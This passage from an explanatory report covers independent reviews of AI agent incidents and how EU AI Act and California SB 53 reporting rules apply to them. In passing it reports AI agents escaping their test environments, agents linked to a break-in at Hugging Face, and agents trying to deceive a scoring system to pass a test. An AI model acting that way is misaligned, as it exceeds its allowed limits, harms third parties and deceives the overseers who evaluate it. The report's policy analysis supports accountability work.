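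OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report. METR says that, except in cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stands by its findings but admits that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers. The NTSB did not face this problem in Tempe because it did not need Uber's invitation to investigate.

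Anthropic has given METR broader terms: an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. The July plan also included access to the models. AISI intends to bring in METR as well. If these plans go ahead, METR will have reviewed all three cases. That would make the cases easier to compare, but a gap in METR's methods could affect every review.

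### Reporting duties in Europe and California

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI decided for themselves how much to tell the public. The law can require a report to the authorities, but the conditions that trigger this requirement were not written for agents that escape their test environments.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports and explicitly includes cyberattacks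 among the incidents to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
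- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
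| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also asks for a root cause analysis. Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how companies should carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

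The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category well. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its report would have been due by 29 July if they were serious enough to count. Neither company's public disclosure shows whether it met the deadline, because reports to the AI Office do not have to be public.

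The Act also might not apply at all, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this covers a prototype it never meant to sell. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear from the Act whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts.

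SB 53 fits these incidents less well. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scoring system in order to pass a test that was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A regulator would have to decide whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer and whether it shows a higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its incidents, so the law probably doesn't cover them. AISI doesn't have to report under either set of rules, because it doesn't develop the models it tests.

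Like the American rules for car crashes, both sets of rules mainly cover harm that has already happened. AISI's case may not be reportable because the person refused to approve the harmful code, which might otherwise have led to a reportable cyberattack.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the EU's AI Act applies, the Commission could require much of the access that METR had to negotiate.
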